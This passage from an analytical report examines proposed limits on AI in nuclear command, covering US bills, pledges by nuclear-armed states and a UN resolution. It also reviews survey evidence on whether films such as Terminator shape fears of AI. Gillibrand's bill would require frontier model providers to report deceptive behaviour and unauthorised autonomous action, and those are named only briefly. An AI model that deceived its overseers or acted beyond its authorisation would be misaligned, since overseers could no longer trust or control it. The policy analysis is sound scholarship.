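The pattern-recognition software in this example is narrow, so the bill would restrict narrow AI. Puwal is right that this is a disadvantage for anyone who wants such a weapon. The argument for accepting the disadvantage is that a nuclear weapon should not explode in a place that no person chose, whether or not the software thinks for itself.

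The wording has two faults that make the ban weaker than its sponsors presumably wanted. First, it covers the selection of targets "for the purposes of launching" a weapon, so a lawyer could argue that it does not apply to a missile that selects its target in flight. The second and more serious fault is that the ban may not cover automatic launch. Suppose a computer fires missiles at a fixed list of targets whenever its sensors detect an attack. People chose the list, so the computer arguably selects nothing and, like the missile with three warheads, is not an autonomous weapons system. A court might avoid this result by treating the decision to attack as part of selecting a target, but a better law would forbid a machine to decide on a launch.

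### Defence laws from 2024 to 2026

Congress approved a weaker statement in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, the annual law that sets military policy. Section 1638, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, makes it American policy that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out a president's nuclear decisions. A positive action is something a person must do before the process can continue, such as turning a key, so merely giving an officer the chance to press a stop button does not meet this standard.

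Section 1638 assumes that the armed forces will use AI and sets a condition on that use. It is a statement of policy and does not ban funding. The quoted principle concerns carrying out a president's decision, so it would not limit AI that helped persuade the president to make that decision.

Several senators tried to go further in 2026. In March Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to authorise a nuclear launch, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put a similar rule into its draft of the defence act for fiscal year 2027. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft forbids the use of AI and autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The rule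 would cover the computer with the fixed list of targets, because the ban no longer depends on who selected the targets.

A general fear of AI, such as the belief that it will soon turn on its makers, probably did not motivate the rule, because the same draft encourages other military uses of AI. The committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's adoption of lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the new technologies. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the draft also authorises a separate combatant command for autonomous systems and directs the department to prepare for the wide use of AI agents.

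The committee chose to supervise other autonomous weapons rather than ban them. People would have to be able to intervene or stop the systems, which would also need a fail-safe that allows manual control and records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon's testing office would check whether they worked in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, though the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The committee also wanted a register of failures and near misses. These measures guard against unreliable machines, so they address the concerns of Shanahan and Lin much more directly than they address the scenario in *Terminator 2*.

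The committee approved the draft by 18 votes to 9, but the nuclear rule did not quickly become law. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its own version of the act in July by 219 to 206. The Senate had not yet begun its debate because a vote to open it had failed, and the two chambers would still have to agree on a common text. The Democrats who blocked the debate cited the war with Iran and the size of the budget, and their leader, Chuck Schumer, did not list AI among his reasons.

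### Gillibrand's ban on AI in nuclear targeting

The committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York had proposed on 2 June in the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Her bill would bar the Pentagon from using AI to select targets for a nuclear weapon, or to launch or detonate one. It goes further than the 2023 bill because it names AI directly and makes no exception for systems under meaningful human control.

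The difference matters for a planning program that sorts satellite photographs and proposes a list of missile bases, which an officer then checks. The 2023 bill would allow this, because the officer controls the selection. Gillibrand's bill might forbid it, depending on whether judges or Pentagon lawyers decide that a proposal counts as "selection". Another section of her bill suggests the program might be allowed, since that section would let AI support analysis, prioritisation and recommendations as long as the software does not replace accountable human judgement.

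Puwal's worry about accidental bans applies more strongly here than to the 2023 bill. Gillibrand uses the same broad legal definition of AI as Mineiro, which is not limited to machine learning. It may therefore cover some of the older rule-based software that planners use to retarget missiles, as well as a warhead's fuse if the fuse calculates when to explode. A missile with several warheads would escape the bill's separate ban on autonomous weapons because it would count as "semi-autonomous", meaning that it engages only targets an operator has selected. The Secretary of Defense would still have to certify it after legal review and testing. Exempting a short list of older technologies would remove most of these doubts.

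The bill is also inconsistent about these nuclear uses. One section forbids them outright, but an earlier section lists them among the "high-consequence" applications that a senior official, at least an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, could approve after testing, legal review and other checks. The overlap is careless in a law on this subject, although the ban would presumably prevail. *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026), from the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, calls the ban "an absolute prohibition".

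Most other nuclear uses of AI would remain legal. The Secretary could classify AI in nuclear command as high-consequence. An official would then have to approve it, and the Pentagon would normally have to notify Congress 15 days before first using it. In extraordinary circumstances, the notice could come up to 48 hours after first use. A critic named González told Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign policy magazine, that it was misleading to suggest the bill would "prohibit" military AI. That criticism is fair when applied to the approval process, but not to the nuclear ban.

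Gillibrand said she wanted the ban so that human beings, "not unaccountable machines", would make the most critical decisions, and that she did not want to stifle technological progress. Another part of her bill addresses concerns that resemble those about AGI. It would require companies that supply the most powerful general-purpose models to report deceptive behaviour, unauthorised autonomous action and automated research towards increasingly powerful AI. The nuclear ban applies equally to a simple image classifier, so the bill does not show that fear of such behaviour was also a reason for the ban.

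The bill faced a hostile administration. Defense One (2026) reports that on the day Gillibrand introduced it, President Trump issued an order calling for the rapid use of AI against "any and all threats" to the country.

### Pledges by nuclear-armed states

The best-known international pledge came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement covers only that decision, so both countries could use AI in early warning, planning and targeting without breaking it. It doesn't define control or provide a way for either side to check that the other complies.

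By 2026 seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had made some public commitment to human control, according to the Arms Control Association, whose list omits Israel and North Korea. The commitments differ in what they cover. In February 2026 India's foreign secretary promised that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". Russia reported in May that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear affairs. China's white paper of November 2025 gives people "ultimate responsibility" and puts all relevant weapons under human control. France cited a promise it made with Britain and the United States in 2022 to keep people involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use.

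The 2022 joint promise is broader than the Biden–Xi statement because it also covers the information leaders receive. An automatic warning that reached a president before any officer had looked at it would break the 2022 promise if the warning counted as critical. It would still be consistent with the Biden–Xi statement, because the president would decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

Small changes in wording can matter for the same reason. In its 2022 posture review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions. In its May 2026 report to a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Trump administration promised a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing those decisions, but left out the phrase "all actions critical to". The new wording may only be shorthand, but read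 literally, it would allow several automatic steps as long as a person took part somewhere in the process.

None of these pledges rules out using AI. In 2022 Britain promised to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which still allows extensive use of AI.

A treaty based on the 2023 bill would also face disagreement over the phrase "meaningful human control". In December 2024 Russia objected to using it in international agreements, saying it has no clear definition in international law. Russia had similar objections to "predictability" and "reliability". Pakistan supports meaningful human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and wants all nuclear-armed states to endorse it. Russia has a point, since the bill had to supply its own definition, but a treaty could do the same. The association reports that the major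 nuclear powers have no agreed definitions and are not actively discussing how to apply the principle.

### The votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. Six nuclear-armed states voted against: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted against.

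The resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology", so it accepts AI in some of them rather than banning it. In a passage that Kimball quotes, the Assembly also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Four of the six opponents had made, or would soon make, a similar promise.

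A government could have voted against the resolution for several reasons, and the vote doesn't show which. The resolution demands human control "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", a goal that nuclear-armed states often resist being hurried towards. The demand also covers command and communications as a whole, whereas the Biden–Xi statement covers a single decision. And a government may be willing to declare its own policy but not to let the Assembly demand one. The vote is therefore poor evidence that these states plan to let machines launch nuclear weapons, but it does show that there is little international agreement behind their separate pledges.

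States without nuclear weapons continued to press the issue in December 2026. *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, describes the first conference to review the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The treaty's 75 parties warned that AI in command and early warning could raise the risks from nuclear weapons, and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine of those states boycotted the conference.

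These 75 countries want to abolish nuclear weapons, so they have less reason than anyone to protect military uses of AI. Yet even they asked for human control and did not call for the removal of AI. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that speakers at a related forum were concerned that AI in defence systems could leave leaders with less time to weigh their options and defuse a crisis. Johnson illustrated the same danger with the Cuban Missile Crisis, and fast software is enough to create it.

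India took a middle position at the United Nations in October. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) quotes its delegate, Manish Tewari, as saying that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports on a vote that autumn about autonomous weapons in general, most of which have nothing to do with nuclear forces.

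### From a ban on machine launch to a ban on all AI

The proposals vary in strictness, and people who argue about "a ban" often mean different ones. The mildest limit is that humans must make the launch decision. Biden and Xi endorsed this as a principle, and Slotkin and the Senate committee would make it American law. The joint pledge by the United States, Britain and France also calls for human involvement in informing a leader and carrying out an order.

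Markey and his co-sponsors would forbid autonomous targeting without human control, while Gillibrand would forbid AI in nuclear targeting altogether. Kimball proposes a firebreak against AI-assisted target selection. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would also limit AI advice on nuclear strategy.

The strictest ban would exclude all AI from nuclear forces, but no bill, resolution or pledge discussed here proposes that. The slogan that McGuire attacked, "no AI in NC3", and Puwal's phrase "banning AI from nuclear defences" both suggest a total ban, but the bill Puwal quoted is much narrower.

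The table applies four of the texts to four possible uses of AI. Its answers are inferences from the wording, which a court or government might read differently.

| Use of AI | 2023 bill | Senate committee draft, 2026 | Gillibrand's bill, 2026 | UN resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computer decides to launch | Probably forbidden, though fixed targets leave a gap | Forbidden | Forbidden | Contrary to the resolution |
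| A missile picks a new target in flight | Probably forbidden | Unclear: a person decided on the launch, but software decides where the warhead explodes | Forbidden | Probably contrary to the resolution |
| Software proposes nuclear targets and an officer chooses | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed under human control |
| Software helps officers to detect missiles | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, perhaps with senior approval | Allowed under human control |

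Puwal's strongest objections apply to the proposals in the second and third rows. Gillibrand's bill, and in some cases Markey's, would hinder the accurate AI-guided weapons he hopes for. But a government could adopt the committee's rule on launch decisions and still pursue almost every benefit he describes. Even Mineiro opposed automatic launch, so the mildest limit has support on both sides of the debate.

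### Wording as evidence of motives

A bill is an imperfect guide to its sponsors' motives. Lawyers on a senator's staff turn a general worry into terms that fit existing law, so a senator frightened by a film could end up with a bill that cites Pentagon directives. Sponsors also choose findings that might win votes, and a reference to the Nuclear Posture Review is more likely to persuade a cautious colleague than one to Skynet. The absence of AGI from the 2023 bill is therefore evidence against Puwal's account, but it does not refute it.

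Legislators do write about AGI, and the evidence would be weaker still if they didn't. With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), a list of proposals from a group that supports military veterans in Congress, includes two for the 2027 defence act that mention AGI. One would add China's progress towards AGI to an annual report on its armed forces. The other would make the Pentagon's chief AI officer responsible for addressing threats from AGI. Different people may have written these proposals and the nuclear bills, so the comparison is not conclusive, but it shows that "artificial general intelligence" was an acceptable phrase in defence legislation by 2026 and that a sponsor who wanted a rule about AGI could have asked for one.

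The events around the 2026 bills also suggest a more immediate motive than films. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) links the Senate draft to the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and Defense One places Gillibrand's bill in the same context. That dispute was about how the armed forces might use models they could already buy. Gillibrand had also demanded an investigation into whether AI helped choose the target of a suspected American strike that hit a girls' school in Iran. Both concerns were about existing software and the people using it.

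Pledges are even harder to interpret. A government may promise human control because it fears an accident, wants to reassure a rival, or never intended to automate the decision and so gives up nothing by promising. Drafts, private correspondence and interviews with the people who wrote the texts would be better evidence of what they feared.

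## Whether films shape what the public and officials expect of AI

The wording of a bill is weak evidence of its sponsors' fears, so Puwal's claim that films prompted calls for a ban needs a more direct test. Films might supply images of AI without changing what people believe about it. They might also change beliefs, for example by persuading viewers that software can have aims of its own. They might change policy too, through voters or through officials who have seen them. Puwal's argument requires films to have changed beliefs, and those beliefs to have changed policy. A newspaper article on AI illustrated with a picture of the Terminator is evidence only that films supply images.

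Most of the research is about autonomous battlefield weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots", rather than nuclear command. It is still useful because critics of those campaigners make almost the same complaint as Puwal and often cite the same films.

### The pictures people have of AI

In March 2020, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues asked a representative sample of 1,936 American adults what first came to mind when they thought about AI (*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). About 11% mentioned science fiction. Only 35 people, fewer than 2%, named the Terminator or Skynet, while 45 named Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Almost half gave a general answer about science or technology.

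Counting film titles probably understates the influence of films. More than a quarter of the sample, 554 people, answered "robots", and while some may have been thinking of factory machines, others may have had a film in mind without naming it. *Scary Robots*, a 2019 paper by Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal, reported a similar association in a British survey. Of the 1,078 people interviewed, 42% could give a plausible definition of AI, while 25% thought it meant robots.

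Cave and his colleagues also described eight common stories about the future of AI, four hopeful and four fearful, to members of the British public. Only one, in which AI makes life easier, made people more excited than concerned. This doesn't show that films caused the concern, since the researchers supplied the stories and people can find an idea alarming the first time they hear it.

Journalists do borrow from films. In May 2014 diplomats from 87 countries met at the United Nations in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014), by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, describes how the Wall Street Journal covered the meeting by announcing "Judgment Day" for killer robots beside a still from *RoboCop*, while Reuters used an image from *The Terminator*. Films therefore supply some of the images in public debate, though few Americans in 2020 thought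 of a particular film first.

### An experiment with reminders of films

The best-known test of whether these images change opinion is a survey experiment by Carpenter and Kevin Young, published in International Studies Quarterly in 2018. They were responding to a complaint similar to the one Puwal later made. In an article for Good Authority, a political science website, they explain that opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons had accused campaigners of using popular culture to scare the public. Other scholars had suggested that fiction gives people "synthetic experiences", which may train them to think about real events slightly differently.

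Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen from a list. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that they had films in mind, and half answered afterwards. The researchers also called the weapons "killer robots" in some versions of the survey.

Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Opposition was high regardless. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, Carpenter's report on a survey of 1,000 Americans, puts it at 55%, with nearly 40% strongly opposed. Carpenter had already found in 2013 that support for a campaign to ban the weapons did not depend on whether its name included "killer robots". These results probably come from the same set of interviews, so they should count as one experiment.

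The experiment cannot rule out a small effect. Each group had about 500 people and opposition was near 55%, so chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to six percentage points. The experiment could have missed a rise in opposition from 55% to 59% caused by a mention of films. It does make it unlikely that the label or a mention of films accounts for most of the opposition.

A more serious limitation is that the survey asked the treatment group about films rather than showing them one. Nearly every adult American had already heard of the Terminator. If decades of such stories had made the whole population more fearful, both groups would be equally affected, and one more reminder would change little. To detect that influence, researchers would need a comparison group that had grown up without the films, and no such group exists in the United States any longer.

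Young and Carpenter did find that people who had seen a great deal of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first. The link with viewing habits alone does not show that films cause the opposition, since people who already distrust machines may enjoy films about dangerous ones. The effect of question order is better evidence, because the researchers chose the order. But these devoted fans were a small part of the sample, which makes a chance difference more likely.

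The researchers also asked people to explain their views in their own words, and few mentioned science fiction. Opponents more often cited the need for human moral judgement, the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for a machine's mistake and the danger that a tyrant might use such weapons. People don't always know where their opinions come from, so a film could have influenced someone who never mentioned it. Still, lawmakers can assess these reasons on their merits, and none of them depends on a machine having aims of its own.

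### Viewing habits and changes of mind

Brewer and his colleagues interviewed 1,205 of their original respondents again in September and October 2020, which gives a better idea of whether watching science fiction changes opinion. They measured support for AI on a five-point scale, using questions about its development, public funding for research and a complete ban. They tested whether people's viewing habits in March predicted how their answers changed by the autumn, after accounting for politics, education, income and other differences.

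Watching science fiction made almost no difference by itself. According to the published estimates, someone who watched it nearly every day ended up about 0.06 points more favourable to AI than a similar person who seldom watched it. The margin of error runs from about an eighth of a point less favourable to a quarter of a point more. Following technology news nearly every day was associated with a larger gain, of about 0.3 points.

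However, the effect of science fiction seemed to depend on what else people did. Among people who often talked about technology but seldom followed news about it, estimated support was about three-quarters of a point lower for daily viewers of science fiction than for those who rarely watched it. Among people who followed the news daily but seldom talked about technology, it was about 0.6 points higher for daily viewers. Few people are likely to fit either description exactly, and these interactions together explained less than 1% of the variation in opinion. They suggest that a film can strengthen an impression people get from the news or from friends, rather than create one by itself.

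An earlier experiment that Brewer and colleagues describe supports this reading. Researchers showed people either threatening images, including Skynet, or images of friendly robots, along with an argument that AI would bring progress or disaster. Support for AI was lowest among people who saw a threatening image with a warning of disaster, and highest among those who saw a friendly robot with an argument about progress. A politician who uses Skynet to illustrate a speech about AI and nuclear weapons may therefore be more persuasive.

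Fiction can also change political attitudes when people read or watch it. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) argue that stories are persuasive partly because audiences are less inclined to argue with them. In three experiments, they found that dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action. They studied rebellion against unjust rulers rather than views of technology, and a change measured soon after a story may fade. But their results are a reason not to conclude from Young and Carpenter's experiment that fiction has no influence on politics.

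The direction of any influence is also uncertain. Other surveys have found that regular viewers of science fiction favour technologies such as gene editing and therapeutic cloning more than other people do. Even a frightening film shows its audience that a technology might be possible and powerful, which some viewers find exciting.

### Usefulness, morality and views of military AI

If films do not explain most of the opposition to autonomous weapons, people's expectations of how useful the weapons would be might explain some of it. Michael Horowitz tested this in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016). He told some respondents that autonomous weapons were more effective than other weapons, or that they would protect American troops, and compared their answers with those of respondents who were told neither. Support rose when the weapons seemed more useful.

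In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a reply to Carpenter, Horowitz concluded that opposition to autonomous weapons depended on context. His participants were people who were easy to recruit rather than a cross-section of the country, but when they were given no extra information, their opposition was similar to what Carpenter had found in her survey.

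Carpenter objected in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that every scenario Horowitz added favoured the weapons. Horowitz had not asked people to imagine civilian deaths or robots going haywire. He answered that he had deliberately tested whether people would still oppose the weapons after hearing good news about them, since Carpenter had already shown that they started out opposed. He expected bad news to increase the opposition. Both are right about the experiment. It showed that opinion can move in favour of the weapons, but not how opinion would settle after a debate in which people heard both cases.

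The disagreement between Horowitz and Carpenter matters because Puwal treats opposition as a mistake about technology that accurate information would correct. Information did change the views of some of Horowitz's respondents. But Carpenter argued that he had asked people what was useful, not what was right, and many of her own respondents had given moral reasons. Someone who thinks that no machine should choose whom to kill has not made a factual error, and could accept that AI has no ulterior motives without changing their mind.

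Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises a later experiment that Rosendorf and three colleagues ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what people heard about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Respondents reacted to the risks similarly in all four countries, and the type of enemy made no significant difference. The risk of hitting the wrong target is an ordinary concern about reliability, the kind that Shanahan and Lin raise about nuclear systems.

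*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence, from a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey covered six military uses of AI, some lethal and some not, in which the system advised a person, acted with a person's approval or acted alone. Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as the system became more independent. In every country, people were least willing to accept lethal force without human control.

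They then looked at which attitudes went with these answers. People who thought AI was beneficial in general were much more likely to support its military use. People with hawkish views on foreign policy were also more likely to support it, though to a lesser degree. A principled objection to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly when the machine could kill without human approval. Respondents distinguished between a machine that kills by itself and one that helps a person, as do most of the proposed nuclear limits.

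Jungherr and colleagues expected people who saw AI as risky to be less supportive of military AI, but they were more supportive. This result counts against the idea that fear of AI produces opposition to its military use. The researchers suggest that some people see AI as a dangerous technology that their own country must therefore have. If so, fear might lead the public to demand more military AI. The study did not test films as an explanation, and its result is a correlation, so it cannot show how someone would react to watching *The Terminator*.

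### Polls closer to nuclear weapons

Jungherr and his colleagues sorted uses of AI by lethality and human control, not by type of weapon. Their results suggest that the public would dislike automatic nuclear launch most, but nuclear weapons differ from drones in ways that could change the answers. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of American adults in August 2025, 48% said the government should never use AI to determine the target of a military strike, and 24% said it should be able to. The poll did not distinguish between software that proposes a target and software that makes the final choice, or between conventional and nuclear strikes.

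*Out of the Loop*, a 2025 paper by Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz, dealt more directly with nuclear launch. It tested how British members of parliament and ordinary citizens judged different kinds of nuclear threat in a hypothetical crisis after Russia had invaded Estonia. A threat backed by an automated launch system could be more credible than one that left the decision to a person, probably because a leader may back down but a machine already programmed to fire will not. Politicians can therefore see automatic launch as dangerous because it is predictable, unlike Skynet, which is dangerous because it stops obeying.

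The most useful poll for testing Puwal's claim would ask supporters of a ban on AI in nuclear defences what they think would go wrong, and offer answers including a false alarm, a hacked system and a machine with its own aims. Existing results on autonomous weapons suggest that many would not choose the last answer, but they do not settle the question for nuclear forces.

### Whether concern falls as knowledge rises

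If people fear AI mainly because they mistake fiction for fact, those who know the technology well should fear it less. Brewer and his colleagues found some support for this. Better-educated people viewed AI more favourably, and people who followed technology news were less likely to mention science fiction when asked about AI.

But those who followed technology news were also more likely to mention danger. Brewer and his colleagues looked for answers that presented AI as a Pandora's box, a technology with consequences nobody can control. The odds of such an answer rose by 34% with each step up a four-point scale of news use, while the odds of describing AI as a source of progress rose by 27%. News seems to have given people more reasons for both hope and worry, even though most of the coverage was favourable.

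It is harder to attribute fear of AI to films when the people who hold it build language systems. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 480 specialists in natural language processing for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*. About 36% agreed, at least weakly, that decisions made by AI or machine learning systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Most did not, but with that many specialists agreeing, the fear cannot simply be the result of ignorance. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so excitement about chatbots does not explain the figure.

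The 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues had similar results. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Most also thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. More than 70% expressed substantial or extreme concern about harms that don't require a machine to rebel: false information, manipulation of public opinion and authoritarian control.

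These surveys are imperfect tests of how knowledge affects expectations of AI. Researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. Machine-learning specialists have no special knowledge of nuclear crises. They also watch films, and a few may have entered the field because of them. Fear about AI at some point this century also does not mean that today's missile-warning software is dangerous.

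Greater knowledge of AI is associated with more optimism about its effects, but with almost no difference in views on regulation. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, published in April 2025, 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Yet 58% of the public and 56% of the experts were more concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far.

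Puwal is therefore partly right that informed people are less gloomy. But his argument fails where it links gloom to regulation, because the experts were much more hopeful than the public yet just as worried about weak regulation. A person can expect great benefits from a technology and still want rules for its most dangerous uses, as Mineiro did when she opposed automatic nuclear launch.

### How campaigners and diplomats use films

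Even if films have little effect on most voters, they could influence policy through the small number of people who write it. Carpenter studied such people in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016) by interviewing leading campaigners against autonomous weapons and observing their events. Her method can show how people choose their arguments, which a survey cannot, but it relies partly on what campaigners are willing to say about their motives.

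By her account, journalists drew on the films before campaigners did. They were comparing military robots to the Terminator and the Cylons of *Battlestar Galactica* by 2007. Scientists worried about autonomous weapons formed a committee in 2009 and asked established disarmament groups for help. The groups refused because they feared that people would dismiss the subject as science fiction or accuse them of spreading Hollywood panic. They did not launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots until 2013.

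The campaign then chose a name that sounded like a film title. Some campaigners expected critics to mention science fiction anyway, and thought the campaign might as well raise it first and move on to the real weapons. In reports and meetings with governments, campaigners used the terms "fully autonomous weapons" and "meaningful human control", a phrase that Senator Markey's bill later used. Their concerns included whether a robot could tell a soldier from a civilian and whether such weapons would make wars more likely.

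At the Geneva meeting in 2014, no campaigner cited *RoboCop* or *The Terminator* in the formal debate. Only defenders of autonomous weapons referred to science fiction, because they wanted to show that the campaign was exaggerating. Nils Melzer, a legal expert, opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised an objective view of the weapons rather than a demonising one. Puwal begins his article with the same film for much the same purpose.

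Carpenter's 2014 article probably understates the campaign's use of films. She writes that the campaign generally avoided science fiction metaphors apart from its name. But her 2016 paper cites an article on the campaign's website called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages", which its coordinator, Mary Wareham, published three months before the meeting in Geneva. The campaign seems to have used films to attract public attention and left them out when it addressed diplomats. If so, the films still only advertised arguments about law and human control, which do not depend on them.

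People on both sides have said that films influence the debate. In a passage quoted by the Estonian think tank ICDS (2018), Scharre, who supports limits on AI in nuclear command, wrote that he was "continually struck" by the influence of the *Terminator* films on discussions of autonomous weapons. He wondered whether people would fear these weapons at all without the films. Scharre has taken part in many such discussions, so his impression deserves some weight. But he only asked whether the films cause the fear, and people may mention them as a convenient example of a fear they already had.

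### Reagan and *WarGames*

The clearest case of a film affecting policy is *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war, thinking he is playing a game. According to *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyberwar by the journalist Fred Kaplan, President Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after its release. The following week he described the plot to a meeting of officials and members of Congress, and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a break-in could really happen.

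Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984, fifteen months after asking the question, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, the first presidential directive on the security of government computers.

The sequence is good evidence that the film prompted Reagan's question, because he described the film as he asked it. It is weaker evidence that the film caused the directive, because specialists had known about the danger for years. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967 that outsiders could break into shared computers. *WarGames* seems to have made Reagan interested in the problem. Officials might have persuaded him to act without the film, though probably later.

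The film was also more realistic than the usual comparison with *The Terminator* suggests. Its writers had consulted Ware, who told them that the break-in was plausible. His warning reached the president through the film after failing for years to reach him through official reports. Although the film includes a computer that can launch missiles by itself, the directive did not restrict thinking machines. Reagan's staff instead wrote a policy about the real weakness that the story showed. The policy had its own problems, since it gave the National Security Agency a large role in protecting civilian computers, which Congress reduced in 1987.

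### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

President Biden's case seems to support Puwal better. The Associated Press reported in October 2023 that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David before he signed his executive order on AI. The villain, the Entity, is the kind of machine Puwal has in mind, a self-aware AI that has its own plans and sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, watched the film with the president and said that Biden "saw plenty more to worry about".

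Reed's remark supports the claim that a film increased Biden's concern about AI, but it also implies that he may have been worried already. His administration seems to have been, since the White House had published a blueprint for an AI bill of rights in October 2022, nine months before the film came out. According to the same report, Biden had also seen false images of himself and heard how software could imitate a person's voice.

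The order's contents do not resemble a response to the Entity either. Much of it dealt with present or near-term problems such as fraud, discrimination, privacy and the testing of powerful models. It did not restrict AI in nuclear command, so it is not an example of a film producing a nuclear ban. At most, the film may have increased the president's interest in work his staff had already begun, much as *WarGames* did with Reagan. Showing that the film changed a particular rule would require comparing drafts from before and after the screening.

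### The Pentagon's reply to *A House of Dynamite*

The third case concerns missile defence rather than AI. In Kathryn Bigelow's 2025 film *A House of Dynamite*, American interceptors fail to stop a single nuclear missile of unknown origin heading for Chicago. Bloomberg reported that the Missile Defense Agency, the part of the Pentagon responsible for the interceptors, had prepared an internal memo to correct what it considered false assumptions in the film. A character says the interceptors have a 61% chance of success, but according to the memo, the real interceptors had hit their targets in every test for more than a decade.

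The agency's figure is accurate for the few tests it had carried out in that period, but it leaves out earlier failures. Across all tests since 1999, the system's success rate is a little under 60%, close to the number in the film, so the film gave viewers a reasonable estimate. The agency also chooses the test conditions.

The memo shows that officials thought a film might influence opinion about a costly weapons programme, but not that it did. Puwal's article and the speeches in Geneva are similarly limited as evidence. A person who rebuts a film presumably believes that others have taken it seriously, but that belief does not show what others think.

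Whether such a film improves a decision depends on how officials use it. In *The Wrath of Khong*, a paper from the US Air Force's university, Slaughter found that science fiction analogies in debates on space policy did not help people judge what was at stake or predict whether a policy would succeed, whereas historical analogies did. Slaughter still thought science fiction was often useful for exploring imaginary future wars. Reagan's question fits this view, since he took a possibility from a film and asked a general whether it was real.

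### Warnings that sound like fiction

Films could also make people too calm about AI. The best example is the disarmament groups that refused to help in 2009. Campaigners told Carpenter that the reason was the association with science fiction, which may have delayed an organised campaign by about four years. The groups also had limited money and other causes to support, so films may not have been the only reason, but this evidence is at least as direct as any that films created the opposition to autonomous weapons.

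Even after the campaigners changed their minds, they warned in their first statement on the subject that some people might dismiss autonomous military robots as "science fiction", and they pointed to weapons that already needed little human control. Rendall and colleagues worry that superintelligence could be dismissed in the same way. Puwal's comparison with Skynet carries this risk too. A reader who learns that a nuclear ban is a response to *Terminator 2* may stop reading before considering whether a warning system can recognise a training tape.

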